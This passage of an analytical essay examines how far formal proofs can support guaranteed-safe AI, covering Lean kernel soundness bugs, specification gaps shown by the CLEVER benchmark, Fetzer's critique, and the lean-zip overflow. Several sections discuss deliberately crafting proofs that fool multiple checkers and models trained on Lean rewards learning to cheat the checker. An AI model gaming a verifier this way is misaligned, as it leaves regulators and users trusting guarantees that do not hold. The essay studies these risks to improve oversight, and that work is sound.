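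The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that tests Lean checkers. A November 2026 round has 36 entries, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, and 97 invalid proofs that they should reject. Lean4Lean, nanoda and the official kernel reject all 97, but six of the 36 accept the same invalid proof, which concerns the rules for reasoning about data types. Judging by their names, the six include two pairs that are each variants of one program, so about four separate projects share the mistake. A perfect score does not rule out other errors, because the suite tests only for faults that somebody has thought of.

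The number of entries overstates the number of independent attempts for other reasons too. The site has also hosted Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda*, an experimental checker that began as a copy of nanoda. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda with support from the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, and at the same time drafted a book to help others write checkers (Morrison and Bailey 2024). Such a book helps more people write checkers, but a mistake in it could end up in all of them.

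This assumes that false proofs arise by chance. An author who wants a false proof accepted can run both checkers in private and submit only what passes. Even if the checkers' faults were independent and a random false proof had a 10⁻⁶ chance of passing both, the probability that at least one of a million random attempts would pass is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent.

Kumar's proof shows that an author can find a fault in each checker separately and then combine them, which takes far fewer attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, each fault takes about 1,000 attempts to find, so two checkers require about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. A third checker would add another 1,000, whereas the independence calculation would multiply the total by 1,000. These figures are only illustrative, since a clever author does not search at random and some pairs of faults cannot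 be combined in one proof. But once an author has found a pair that can, both checkers will accept the false proof with probability 1.

A regulator can recover some of the protection by using checkers that the proof's author could not test against, such as private checkers or versions released after the proof arrived. Kumar's proof failed on a copy of nanoda that was only a week newer.

### De Moura's defence and Lean4Lean

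In January 2026, *The State of Lean* (de Moura 2026) described Lean's design as a small trusted kernel, with proofs that people can export and check independently. After the Collatz bug, de Moura argued that the design had survived. He wrote that the fault was in the program, not in Lean's logic, and that people writing proofs in the ordinary way could not trigger it, because the software that reads their files catches the bad definition before the kernel sees it. He also wrote that checking with an independent kernel still worked, since the false proof had needed two distinct bugs in two programs, but that users must keep both programs up to date.

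The defence is strongest on repair. The developers fixed the bug in an hour, and anyone with an exported proof could recheck it on the new version. Test reports and expert opinions about safety cannot be rechecked as quickly. The argument from two distinct bugs was weakened within a month, when Selsam's report showed that a single fault could make both the official kernel and nanoda accept an invalid proof.

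Lean4Lean aims to prevent soundness bugs in a proof assistant, not just repair them. Carneiro sees three ways to do this: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. He expects little from testing, because soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. Lean4Lean is a complete second implementation of Lean's proof checker that can check all of Mathlib, though it takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. Because Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, he can also use it to prove that his checker follows a precise statement of Lean's rules. He has done this for some representative parts, and the work has exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel.

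The largest theoretical gap concerns inductive types, the general mechanism for defining new kinds of data in Lean. Carneiro has not yet worked out exactly what a valid definition adds to the logic. His proofs do not yet cover this part of the kernel, which is the most troublesome and is where the Collatz fault occurred. Breitner has started to work around the problem with a tool that translates such definitions into simpler ones, which are easier to check.

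A finished Lean4Lean would still rest on a proof that some kernel has to accept. A bug in that kernel could hide an error in Carneiro's proof only if the proof exploited the bug, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Lean's rules must also be free of contradiction, and proving that a program follows them cannot establish this. Carneiro earlier proved the rules consistent, assuming that standard set theory with some stronger axioms is consistent, but that proof does not directly apply to new features in Lean 4.

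### How much of the 1979 doubt returns

De Millo and colleagues supposed that their imaginary verifier had made no mistake, and the events of 2026 show that this was a real concession. But the doubt these events raise is narrower than theirs, because it concerns a handful of kernels and not every program proof. People do read, rewrite and attack those kernels, now with a great deal of help from AI. This scrutiny seems good enough for honest mistakes. The worst bugs of 2026 took deliberate construction to trigger, and a person or an AI sincerely trying to prove a safety bound is very unlikely to hit one.

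Guaranteed safe AI is also supposed to handle proofs from an AI that may be trying to get past the checker. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two Lean and formal-methods specialists, who sign themselves Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will escape notice. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-written Lean proof passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and at least 48 hours pass before anyone finds the flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement.

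Max's main reason is the way companies train models. Lean is attractive for training because it can supply rewards automatically, but a model rewarded for accepted proofs is also rewarded for fooling the checker. He notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its Lean bugs by looking for them or found some because a model was cheating. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he is betting on the people who would investigate. An exported proof is an inert file that they can safely examine in many ways, and a trick that fools the kernel tends to look odd in at least one of them. For instance, Lean immediately rejects the faulty definition from the Collatz proof when someone writes it back out as ordinary Lean source.

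Thomas has a good case, but it depends on somebody being suspicious. People are suspicious of a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and those who looked at Kumar's files, or had Claude look, could see that he had cheated. A proof that an AI system is safe is what its developer promised and the regulator hoped for, so nobody would have the same reason to look. The proof might also be millions of lines long, and Thomas worries most about exploits buried in very large proofs. A regulator would therefore have to routinely pay people to attack each proof after the kernels accept it, and run the proof again whenever a kernel changes.

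## Whether the specification says what was meant

If the kernels have no faults and the people the regulator pays to attack the proof find nothing wrong, the AI system provably meets its specification. But Lipton's program also met its specification, which any program would have met, so the regulator still has to ask whether the specification expresses what anyone wanted.

### The objection in 1979

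De Millo and colleagues opened their paper with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how someone offering a precise definition of correctness intends to show that it is the same as our vague feeling for correctness.

No proof can show that a specification says what was meant, because a proof connects one formal statement with another and an intention is not a formal statement. Someone could write the intention down in logic so that a machine could compare it with the specification, but that would produce a second specification, open to the same doubt. De Millo and colleagues thought this was obvious and were dismayed to learn that verifiers disputed it. They did not object to informal steps, but they wondered whether the verifiers had forgotten the one from intention to specification.

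They also made the more practical complaint that the specification of an algorithm is short and may stay the same for centuries, whereas the specification of a working system is long and peculiar, and may change daily or even hourly. The payroll of the French National Railroad needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for uphill and downhill. The specifications of compilers and operating systems filled volumes, and nobody believed they were complete. Many specifications were about as long as the systems they described, so a person who did not trust the program would gain little by reading the specification instead.

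Their last point was that proving a program agrees with its specification is worth something only if people derived the two separately. In practice, when a program fails, programmers change either the program or the specification to fit the other until the two agree. According to Aktagon Signals, Gavran thinks this argument was weak in 1979 and is weaker now, because people decide which of the two to change. His answer depends on a person seeing the conflict, which is less certain when an AI writes both.

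### A specification for sorting

The obvious specification for a program meant to sort a list of whole numbers is that the output is in order, meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3 meets this specification. So does one that always returns an empty list, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order.

We can rule out both programs by adding that the output is a rearrangement of the input, so that every number occurs equally often in each. For whole numbers, exactly one output now satisfies both conditions for any given input, and the specification looks finished. It still leaves a good deal unstated:

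- **Which input it means.** Suppose the program keeps its input in a variable a and its output in b, and the postcondition compares a with b after the run. A program that empties both variables passes. The specification has to refer to the value that a had at the start.
- **Ties.** If the list contains customer records and the program sorts them by surname, two customers called Smith may come out in either order. The owner may have wanted them to stay in the order in which they joined.
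- **Alphabetical order.** Swedish puts Å after Z, and English readers look for it under A.
- **Time.** A program that takes a century passes. Under Hoare's original method, so does one that never finishes.
- **Side effects.** The program may also send the customer list to a stranger.

The owner would call most of these failures obvious, but probably only after seeing them.

Gaps of this kind occur in practice. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from FVAPPS, an earlier collection of Lean programming problems with automatically generated specifications. The problem asks for the least money needed to win every vote in an election where some voters will follow others for free. The specification required only that the answer be at least zero, that it not exceed the cost of paying everyone, and that it be right in a few trivial cases. A program that returns 0 for every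 election meets these requirements, and Lean accepts the proof. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described the theorem about lean-zip, a compression library, as proved for every possible input. That theorem would also hold for a program that compresses nothing, and AI Engineer (2026) points out that the version he presented in May covers only inputs below one gibibyte.

### When the specification is easier to read than the program

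The usual reply is that a specification is at least shorter than the code, so people have less to inspect. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects that once AI automates proof, the main difficulty will be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. He regards this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He looks forward to programmers ignoring AI-generated code as they already ignore the machine code a compiler produces.

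Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, also wants to combine AI with formal proof, but he considers the difficulty of specifying goals one of two overwhelming obstacles to programming with AI. *The Specification Spectrum* uses the term "specification inversion" for the problem that someone must write a flawless and comprehensive specification of an AI-generated system before anyone can prove the system entirely correct.

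Kleppmann's reply works well for sorting. A reader who understands the two conditions does not have to study any particular algorithm, and the same conditions apply to algorithms not yet invented. Fermat's Last Theorem is an even easier case, since the comparator could check Claude's theorem against a one-line statement that people had already accepted.

The reply fails when the requirement itself consists of many decisions. Any specification of the railway's payroll has to include the 3,000 pay rates, because they are what the railway wants. Thakur and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem with MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint. A specification of MD5 has to describe the exact computation, so it is more or less the program itself. When an AI translates a program from C to Rust, the old program can serve as the specification, so nobody has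 to write a new one, but the proof then guarantees that the translation keeps the old program's mistakes.

Developers can also keep a specification short by leaving things out. A one-page specification of a large system may be accurate and worth proving, provided everyone remembers that the proof covers only what is on the page. The requirement "the system causes no harm" is short in English, but a formal version could fill many volumes because it would have to define harm.

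### Kinds of safety specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rate kinds of safety specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table below describes what someone would have to examine to find out what a specification means.

| Level | Specification | What settles its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | The judges |
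| 2 | Rules in ordinary language | An opaque AI system that interprets them |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The text |
| 4 | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | The text and the networks |
| 5 | Formal parts that an AI writes and people audit | The text |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | The text |
| 7 | A complete account of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The text |

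Engineers already routinely write level 3 specifications, such as that a robot will not collide with anything or that a drone will stay within a safe region. Working at the level of the whole system can help, because engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian without defining what it means for the car's neural network to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

More general systems are harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. The developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. Some researchers have proposed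 formal definitions of harm based on causation. Dalrymple and colleagues think it may still be feasible to write a specification like this by hand.

A developer could measure something simpler that usually correlates with harm, but a capable system that optimises against this substitute may break that correlation. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues think a safety specification may have to be very accurate. They also insist that a system must be able to satisfy the specification completely. A reward with no upper limit always gives the system a reason to push further, and a bounded specification can reduce that incentive.

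Another option is to learn the specification from people. In reward learning, an algorithm infers a reward function, which scores outcomes, from data such as people's choices. Even an unlimited amount of most kinds of data would fit several reward functions equally well. A driver who never speeds may respect the law or fear the cameras, and the two explanations give different predictions for a road without cameras. The results also depend heavily on the algorithm's assumptions about how people's choices reflect their preferences. People usually cannot interpret the learned function, so a proof could be valid without anyone knowing what it guaranteed.

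Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the AI and a person as players in a game. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the AI does best when it takes the person's feedback into account. A specification could then require that the AI provably benefit the person. This avoids the need for a fixed list of harms, but the world model must include assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Many of the problems of reward learning then return.

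A developer can also set a condition stricter than safety requires, such as that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. The developer can state such a condition without defining harm, but it may exclude many harmless and useful systems.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety share these difficulties, because they too need a formal target of some kind, if only for training. This is a fair answer to people who prefer another approach, but it doesn't help a regulator who has received a proof decide how far to rely on it.

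### Passwords and misinformation

Their list of achievable near-term goals includes a machine that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. This property is narrow enough to state in full. A session must not open for a user unless someone has first supplied a credential that matches the stored one. Every term refers to something inside the computer. Anyone who reads the specification can see that it does not cover a thief with a stolen password or a clerk who resets a password for a persuasive caller.

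A specification requiring that an AI system never spread misinformation has to define which outputs count as claims and which of those claims are false. It also has to deal with true statements that mislead. Experts may disagree about the facts of a new drug, and next year's evidence may change their conclusions. The specification could instead require only that the system never contradict a certain encyclopedia. A verifier might be able to check that property, but it is narrow, and calling the result a proof that the system spreads no misinformation would be misleading.

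Dalrymple and colleagues also count a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier goals. If "certain pathogens" means a list of forbidden sequences, the specification is little more than a rule for comparing strings of letters. This narrow property is easily mistaken for the broader one the public wants, which is that the machine cannot make anything capable of starting an epidemic. A pathogen that nobody has thought of will not be on the list, so the machine could make it even though the proof is valid.

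### What happened when AI wrote the specifications

Kleppmann thinks AI could help to translate between ordinary language and formal specifications. He grants that the translation may lose subtleties, but calls this a "manageable risk". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates differ. Most benchmarks for verified programming cannot test whether AI can do these things, because they supply the specification. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, single out CLEVER for also requiring a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference specification. They claim that a proof has no sampling error, but only with respect to the stated specification.

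CLEVER contains 161 short programming problems, each with a description in ordinary language and a formal specification that a person wrote. The AI has four tasks:

1. It writes a Lean specification from the description, without seeing the reference.
2. It proves that its specification is equivalent to the reference.
3. It writes a program.
4. It proves that the program meets the reference specification.

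People spent an average of 25 minutes on each reference specification and another 15 reviewing it. The models that Thakur and colleagues tested in 2025, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, had ten minutes per problem. Between 71 and 87 per cent of their specifications were valid Lean code, but no method proved more than three of the 161 equivalent to the reference specifications. The best methods completed all four tasks for only one problem, which was to add two numbers.

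Those scores combine two abilities, writing a good specification and proving it equivalent to the reference specification, and a model may manage the first but not the second. Sosso, Arora and Spitters separated the two in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026). They gave newer AI agents the same problems, with better tools and more time. When an agent could not prove the equivalence, it had to say whether its own specification was wrong, the reference was wrong, or both were reasonable readings of the description. A problem counts as a success in the table if any of an agent's runs succeeded. Claude had three runs and the other agents had two.

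| Agent's model | Specifications judged valid, of 161 | Specifications proved equivalent to the reference, of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 | 67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 |

Most of the gap between the columns came from the references. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 to be arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. In 48 of the 80, the writer had expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean, most often by writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, the writer of a sorting specification might mean "if the list is not empty, the first output is the smallest number". With "and", the specification requires the list not to be empty, so no program can satisfy it when the input is an empty list. In 21 cases, the writer had misread the description.

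The figures for valid specifications are less certain because they come from the agents' own judgments, and the same model wrote and judged each specification. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work and found its reasoning reliable, but the CLEVER team confirmed only the verdicts on the benchmark.

The equivalence test also had a weakness. For every program f, it asked for a proof that

(f meets specification P on every input) ↔ (f meets specification Q on every input)

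where ↔ means that the two sides are both true or both false. If no program can meet P and no program can meet Q, both sides are false for every f, and the equivalence holds whatever P and Q were supposed to mean. Claude proved two equivalences of this empty kind. Sosso and colleagues recommend that a benchmark also require a program that demonstrably meets each specification.

Proving a program correct often failed to expose a mistake in its specification. Claude proved programs correct against flawed reference specifications in 34 cases, GPT-5.4 in 33 and Kimi in 24. This happened more often when the mistake made the specification weaker and so easier to satisfy. Comparing two specifications exposed far more of the mistakes.

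### Whether AI weakens the objection or hides it

AI help weakens the objection where people make mistakes in writing down what they mean. About half of CLEVER's references contained a mistake that their authors and reviewers had missed. In 77 of the 81 problems that the audit of Claude's runs had marked as flawed, at least one of GPT-5.4 and Kimi reported a fault in the reference. Earlier automated tests of the specifications on many inputs had found only 18 defective ones. A regulator who plans to publish a safety specification should first have several AI systems look for faults in it.

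Ambiguity is harder to remove. In 13 of CLEVER's problems the reference was sound, but none of Claude's specifications matched it, because the description allowed more than one reasonable reading. Many of the disagreements were about unusual inputs at the edge of what the program should accept. In the third run, Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out all the reasonable readings of the 105 problems it had failed to match in the second. Claude produced 290 specifications, but only 15 of them, covering 11 problems, were equivalent to the reference. These problems described small functions and included examples. A plain-language requirement that an AI agent cause no harm would be far more ambiguous, and there is no accepted reference to compare a formal version with.

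If one AI writes the specification, the program and the proof, it may interpret the requirements in a way nobody wanted and follow that interpretation in all three. The proof will then succeed, and the kernel's acceptance will not show that the AI chose between interpretations. This is the 1979 point about independence, which is now stronger. Gavran's answer, that people decide what "correct" means, works only if somebody asks them to choose.

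Developers can have separate AI systems write specifications from the same description, then have a machine either prove them equivalent or find an input on which they differ. If they differ, a person can answer an ordinary question, such as which of the two Smiths should come first, without reading any logic. This method will miss mistakes that the systems share. In the audit, some of the agents' specifications matched a flawed reference because they repeated its mistake.

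For most software, then, AI help should make the specification problem smaller, because the software's owners can answer such questions when asked. With broad safety specifications, people disagree about the answers. An AI can write a formal definition of harm, and a proof that a system satisfies it, long before people agree that the definition is right. AI help is then more likely to hide the problem, because the regulator will receive a definition and proof that look finished.

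## The gap between a verified program and the machine that runs it

Suppose people have agreed on a definition of harm, and sound kernels have accepted a proof that an AI system will cause no harm under that definition. The regulator then knows something about the program, but the program's effects also depend on the computer that runs it, which is a physical object that may differ from anyone's description of it.

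### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, claimed that the idea of verifying programs depends on using the word "program" for both an algorithm, which is a logical structure, and a program in a computer's memory, which is part of a physical machine.

1. A proof shows what follows from axioms, so it can establish facts about abstract objects such as algorithms.
2. A running program is a physical cause. It sits in the memory of a particular computer and makes that computer do things.
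3. People can learn how a physical system will behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.
4. Therefore no proof, on its own, can establish what a machine will do when it runs a program.

Fetzer restated the point in his reply to a critical letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). In his terms, absolute verification is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems. The kind that does apply to them is relative verification, which is not conclusive. Proving the compiler, the operating system and the hardware correct as well does not help, because these are physical systems too.

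Some readers took Fetzer to mean that verification was a waste of effort. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* reproduces a summary by critics that ends with this conclusion. Fetzer called the summary reasonable, as long as guaranteeing performance was understood to be the verifiers' own aim. In his reply to the letter, he said only that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee what a program will do. His premises support only this milder conclusion, because evidence can be worth having even if it falls short of a guarantee.

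Fetzer objected mainly to Hoare's 1969 claim that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" can, in principle, be worked out from its text by deduction alone. Barwise left out those four words when he quoted the claim, and a mathematician, Richard Dudley, wrote in to object. Barwise replied that restoring them does not settle the dispute, because "environment" can mean either a physical computer or a mathematical description of one. Hoare's claim is defensible if the word means the description, but Fetzer's objection applies if it means the physical computer.

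### What a proof can still establish

Verifiers can accept all of Fetzer's premises and restate their claim as a conditional:

If the machine behaves as the model describes, then every run of the program meets the specification.

The proof establishes this whole sentence, but the part after "if" has to be supported by other evidence, such as tests and experience with similar machines. Barwise pointed out that all applied mathematics works like this, and that there is usually no way to prove that a model fits what it describes. He thought there were better grounds for trusting a model of a computer than a model of most other things, because people build computers and know in detail how a program controls the circuits.

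*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) gives much the same answer. Newton proved theorems from three laws of motion. The theorems are about a model, but the model is good enough to land people on the moon. Programmers also work with a model of their machine. It includes the word length (the number of bits in the numbers the machine handles) and the amount of memory, but usually leaves out compiler bugs, overheating and melted components. Paulson says somebody has to deal with every assumption behind this model, though not necessarily by proof. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against people who claim that verification makes testing unnecessary.

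Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, went further and argued in the 2019 mailing-list thread *Fetzer* that it is false to say verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and some specifications are true whatever happens. For example, a specification may require that the machine either prints 7 or does not print 7. The proof takes one step of logic, and it holds for a real machine, even one that is malfunctioning.

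Ladkin's example refutes the claim that no proof can establish anything about a physical machine. But it works only because no machine could violate the specification, and Lipton found the same defect in his own example. A machine could physically violate any useful specification, so Fetzer could reply that no proof can show that a machine meets a useful specification without assuming something about the machine.

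### One line of code on a 32-bit machine

The proof about y := x + 1 had a premise of this kind, since it assumed that the machine adds like the integers. A 32-bit machine stores signed whole numbers from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. The leftmost bit counts as −2³¹, and the others count as ordinary powers of two. Let x be the largest of these numbers:

x = 0111…1 = 2,147,483,647

Adding 1 carries all the way to the left:

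x + 1 = 1000…0 = −2,147,483,648

So, as on Hoare's toy machine, x ≥ 0 was true beforehand and y ≥ 1 is false afterwards, although every line of the proof is still valid. If we write the machine's addition as ⊕, an accurate model of it is

x ⊕ 1 = x + 1, if x < 2³¹ − 1

x ⊕ 1 = −2³¹, if x = 2³¹ − 1

With this model the proof needs a stronger precondition:

{0 ≤ x < 2³¹ − 1} y := x + 1 {y ≥ 1}

1. The instruction now gives y the value x ⊕ 1, so the axiom of assignment requires x ⊕ 1 ≥ 1 beforehand.
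2. If 0 ≤ x < 2³¹ − 1, the first line of the model applies. So x ⊕ 1 equals x + 1, which is at least 1.
3. The rule of consequence gives the triple.

The program has not changed, but whoever supplies x must now make sure that x is not the largest number. The programmer could instead convert x to 64 bits before adding, so that the sum always fits and the original precondition is enough.

Several assumptions remain after either repair. The compiler has to choose the instruction that the model describes, and whether it does depends partly on the language. Java requires the sum to wrap around on overflow, whereas C leaves the result undefined, so a C compiler may assume that overflow never happens. The processor's circuits have to carry out the instruction correctly at the operating temperature and voltage. Nothing else, such as another program or a stray particle that flips a bit, may change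 x or y in the meantime.

Verifiers can replace some of these assumptions with further proofs. Barwise reports that Bevier, Smith and Young argued that if the analysis goes down to individual logic gates, the gap between mathematics and machine becomes too small to matter. A physical gate nearly always behaves like its mathematical counterpart. Their argument works well for gates, but the gap can still be large at higher levels. In the overflow example, every gate works perfectly, and the mistake is in someone's description of what the gates do together.

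The example also shows a limit to Barwise's reassurance that if axioms are close to the truth and the world is continuous enough, the conclusions will be close to the truth too. Computers are not continuous in this sense. The integer model is right for all but one of the 2³¹ non-negative values of x, but for that value it is off by more than four billion.

Testing can give limited help here. On the 32-bit machine x has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer could try them all and would find the case that the integer proof missed. But a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, which is too many to try. Random testing would probably miss the bad case even on the 32-bit machine, since a million random non-negative values of x would have about one chance in 2,000 of including it. Paulson compares a program with this kind of bug to a car that drives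 well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Real cars do not behave like that, so a test drive tells a driver a good deal about roads not yet tried.

### lean-zip

A similar overflow turned up in 2026 beneath a much larger verified program, the compression library lean-zip, which is a Lean version of the widely used zlib. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude write it. According to de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Claude first wrote a readable implementation, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it with little human guidance. A faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one, was still under way. Liang (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 Claude sessions and 653 accepted sets of changes between 19 February and 22 April.

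The main theorem is about a round trip. In ordinary notation,

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d, for every d shorter than 1,024³ bytes

where level is the setting that trades speed against size. The limit of one gibibyte has nothing to do with the compression format. Claude's proof used a fixed allowance of steps, which programmers call fuel, and Claude chose a limit on d that made the allowance sufficient. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it. The corresponding theorem for the raw compressed format, which Liang prints, has no fixed limit and requires only that d be smaller than a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

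*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published by Kiran Gopinathan in April, describes his attempt to break the library by fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures). He removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI doing the work, also Claude, would not learn the code was verified and give up. He also removed the optional links to the original C library so that the tests would run the Lean code.

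Claude set up 16 fuzzers covering compression and five ways of unpacking files. It also built versions of the program with extra checks for illegal memory access, ran other analysis tools, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it. Claude found no memory faults in the verified code and traced the crashes to two bugs outside it.

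**The overflow in Lean's runtime.** The runtime is the software, written partly in C++, that every compiled Lean program needs in order to run. When a Lean program asks for space for n bytes of data, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records and requests 24 + n. It does this sum in 64 bits, where numbers wrap round at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23

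The runtime therefore sets aside 23 bytes, and the program then reads up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. Data that runs past the end of its space can overwrite other parts of memory, and attackers often exploit such faults. A 156-byte ZIP file that listed its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes long triggered the bug. When Gopinathan wrote, the bug affected every version of Lean 4, and a fix was awaiting approval.

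lean-zip also has a module that opens ZIP files. It requested memory based on the size stated in the file, without checking that against the file's actual size. A tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks for this. Nobody had proved any theorems about the module. The module also passed on the false size that triggered the overflow, so the missing check made both failures possible.

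Neither bug makes the round-trip theorem false, because the theorem is about functions on sequences of bytes and does not cover memory allocation. A computer running lean-zip could still overwrite its own memory even though the theorem holds, which illustrates Fetzer's distinction. The two bugs need different remedies. Someone could specify the archive reader and prove it correct in Lean. But further theorems about lean-zip would not have exposed the overflow, which is in the runtime underneath every Lean program. The overflow can be fixed in the same way as y := x + 1, by adding a precondition that keeps the sum in range, in this case n < 2⁶⁴ − 24.

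Gopinathan considers the clean record of the verified code the more remarkable result. It is good evidence that the code is robust, but weaker evidence about the theorem. Lean prevents most memory faults in ordinary programs even without proofs, and Claude credited Lean's type system for the result. The fuzzers mainly tested for crashes and illegal memory access, whereas the theorem rules out wrong answers from a program that runs smoothly.

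### CompCert and seL4

An older case tests a theorem more directly. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested it for the errors this proof rules out, using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and compares their results under different compilers. Gopinathan reports that they found no bugs in the verified parts, which optimise the code, but did find some in the unverified part that first reads the program.

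Paulson also cites this result, and takes the evidence to suggest that people do not find bugs in verified code. He asked Gerwin Klein how his team tests seL4, the verified core of an operating system. They still test several things:

- code within seL4 whose correctness the proof assumes;
- versions of seL4 with settings that the proof does not cover;
- whether the verified code does what its designers intended;
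- speed and other matters of timing;
- how seL4 works with other software.

The third of these is the specification problem again, and the rest concern things outside the proof. More fundamentally, anyone who relies on seL4's proofs assumes that the processor works as its makers describe. Paulson suggests that makers of other products could also test for overheating and for attacks that lower the voltage.

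The known faults in CompCert and lean-zip were at the edge of what people had proved. Liang expects this to be the general pattern, with attackers moving to the layer above or below each verified one. So although Fetzer was right that a proof about software leaves the machine's behavior uncertain, a proof can greatly reduce the number of places where a fault is likely to be, and engineers who know what it covers can focus their testing on the rest.

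### The machine in front of the regulator

The same distinction applies to guaranteed safe AI. In the guarantee ψ(π, m) ≤ ε, the policy π is a mathematical function, but the regulator is responsible for the physical chips that are supposed to compute it. Even if the world model m is perfect, the guarantee applies to those chips only if they compute π.

Sceptics of the proposals have therefore asked how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it cannot make certain pathogens. A buyer can check the proof on a laptop, but to check the synthesiser, the buyer would need its full design and would have to take it apart to look for manufacturing defects and hidden circuits. Giving inspectors that much access creates security risks. The problem is worse with a chatbot, because the user never sees the machine and the company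 could publish a valid proof about one system while running another.

Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is provably compliant hardware, meaning devices with a proof that they obey stated rules. Sensors in such a device would detect tampering and erase its private keys, the secret numbers it uses to sign messages. The device could then no longer identify itself as the one in the proof. This could help the chatbot's user, since the company's hardware could sign a statement of which program it was running, and the user could check the signature from anywhere. Related proposals include AI hardware that works only in certain places, stops after a set time or can be switched off remotely.

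Hardware like this would make the problem smaller, because inspectors could concentrate on one small component instead of everything in the building, much as people who rely on Lean concentrate on its kernel. But the proof that tampering erases the keys would depend on a model of the sensors and the ways someone might tamper. An attack that the model leaves out might not trigger the sensors, just as a proof that left out overflow failed for the largest number. A chip that works only in one country needs a source for its location, perhaps a radio signal, and a proof about its circuits does not show that the signal is genuine. The scheme also depends on unforgeable signatures. Paulson notes that people who verify security systems usually just assume that the encryption is unbreakable.

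Chips are also harder to inspect than proof kernels. Anyone can copy a kernel exactly and read it, but every chip is a separate object that may have a fault even if its design is good. Tamper protection makes inspection harder still, because opening a chip to check it against its design erases its keys. The regulator would have to open a random sample and trust the rest.

If one chip in a hundred didn't match the design, the probability that 300 chips drawn at random from a large batch would all match it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 300 clean inspections are fairly good evidence that fewer than one chip in a hundred is faulty. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in a million is faulty, inspectors would have to open about three million chips and find no faults. The regulator could therefore have a flawless proof that the probability of harm is below one in a billion,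 but far weaker evidence that any particular chip matches the design in the proof.

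## The Strategic Defense Initiative software dispute and the problem of an unknown environment

Inspectors can compare a chip with its design, but they have no design to compare with the surroundings in which the chip will work. In 1985 this difficulty was central to a public argument in the United States about software for shooting down nuclear missiles.

### What the missile shield asked of its software

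In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars. Its software would have to recognise an attack, work out where it came from and where it was heading, track every missile, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. The missile then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The final chance to hit them may last 40 seconds. Computers would therefore have to make most of the decisions.

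In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge invited David Parnas to join a panel on these computing problems at $1,000 a day, he later recalled in *SDI* (1988). He resigned on 28 June. He had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, and he told The New York Times (1985) that he did not object to weapons development in general.

### Parnas's reasons for resigning

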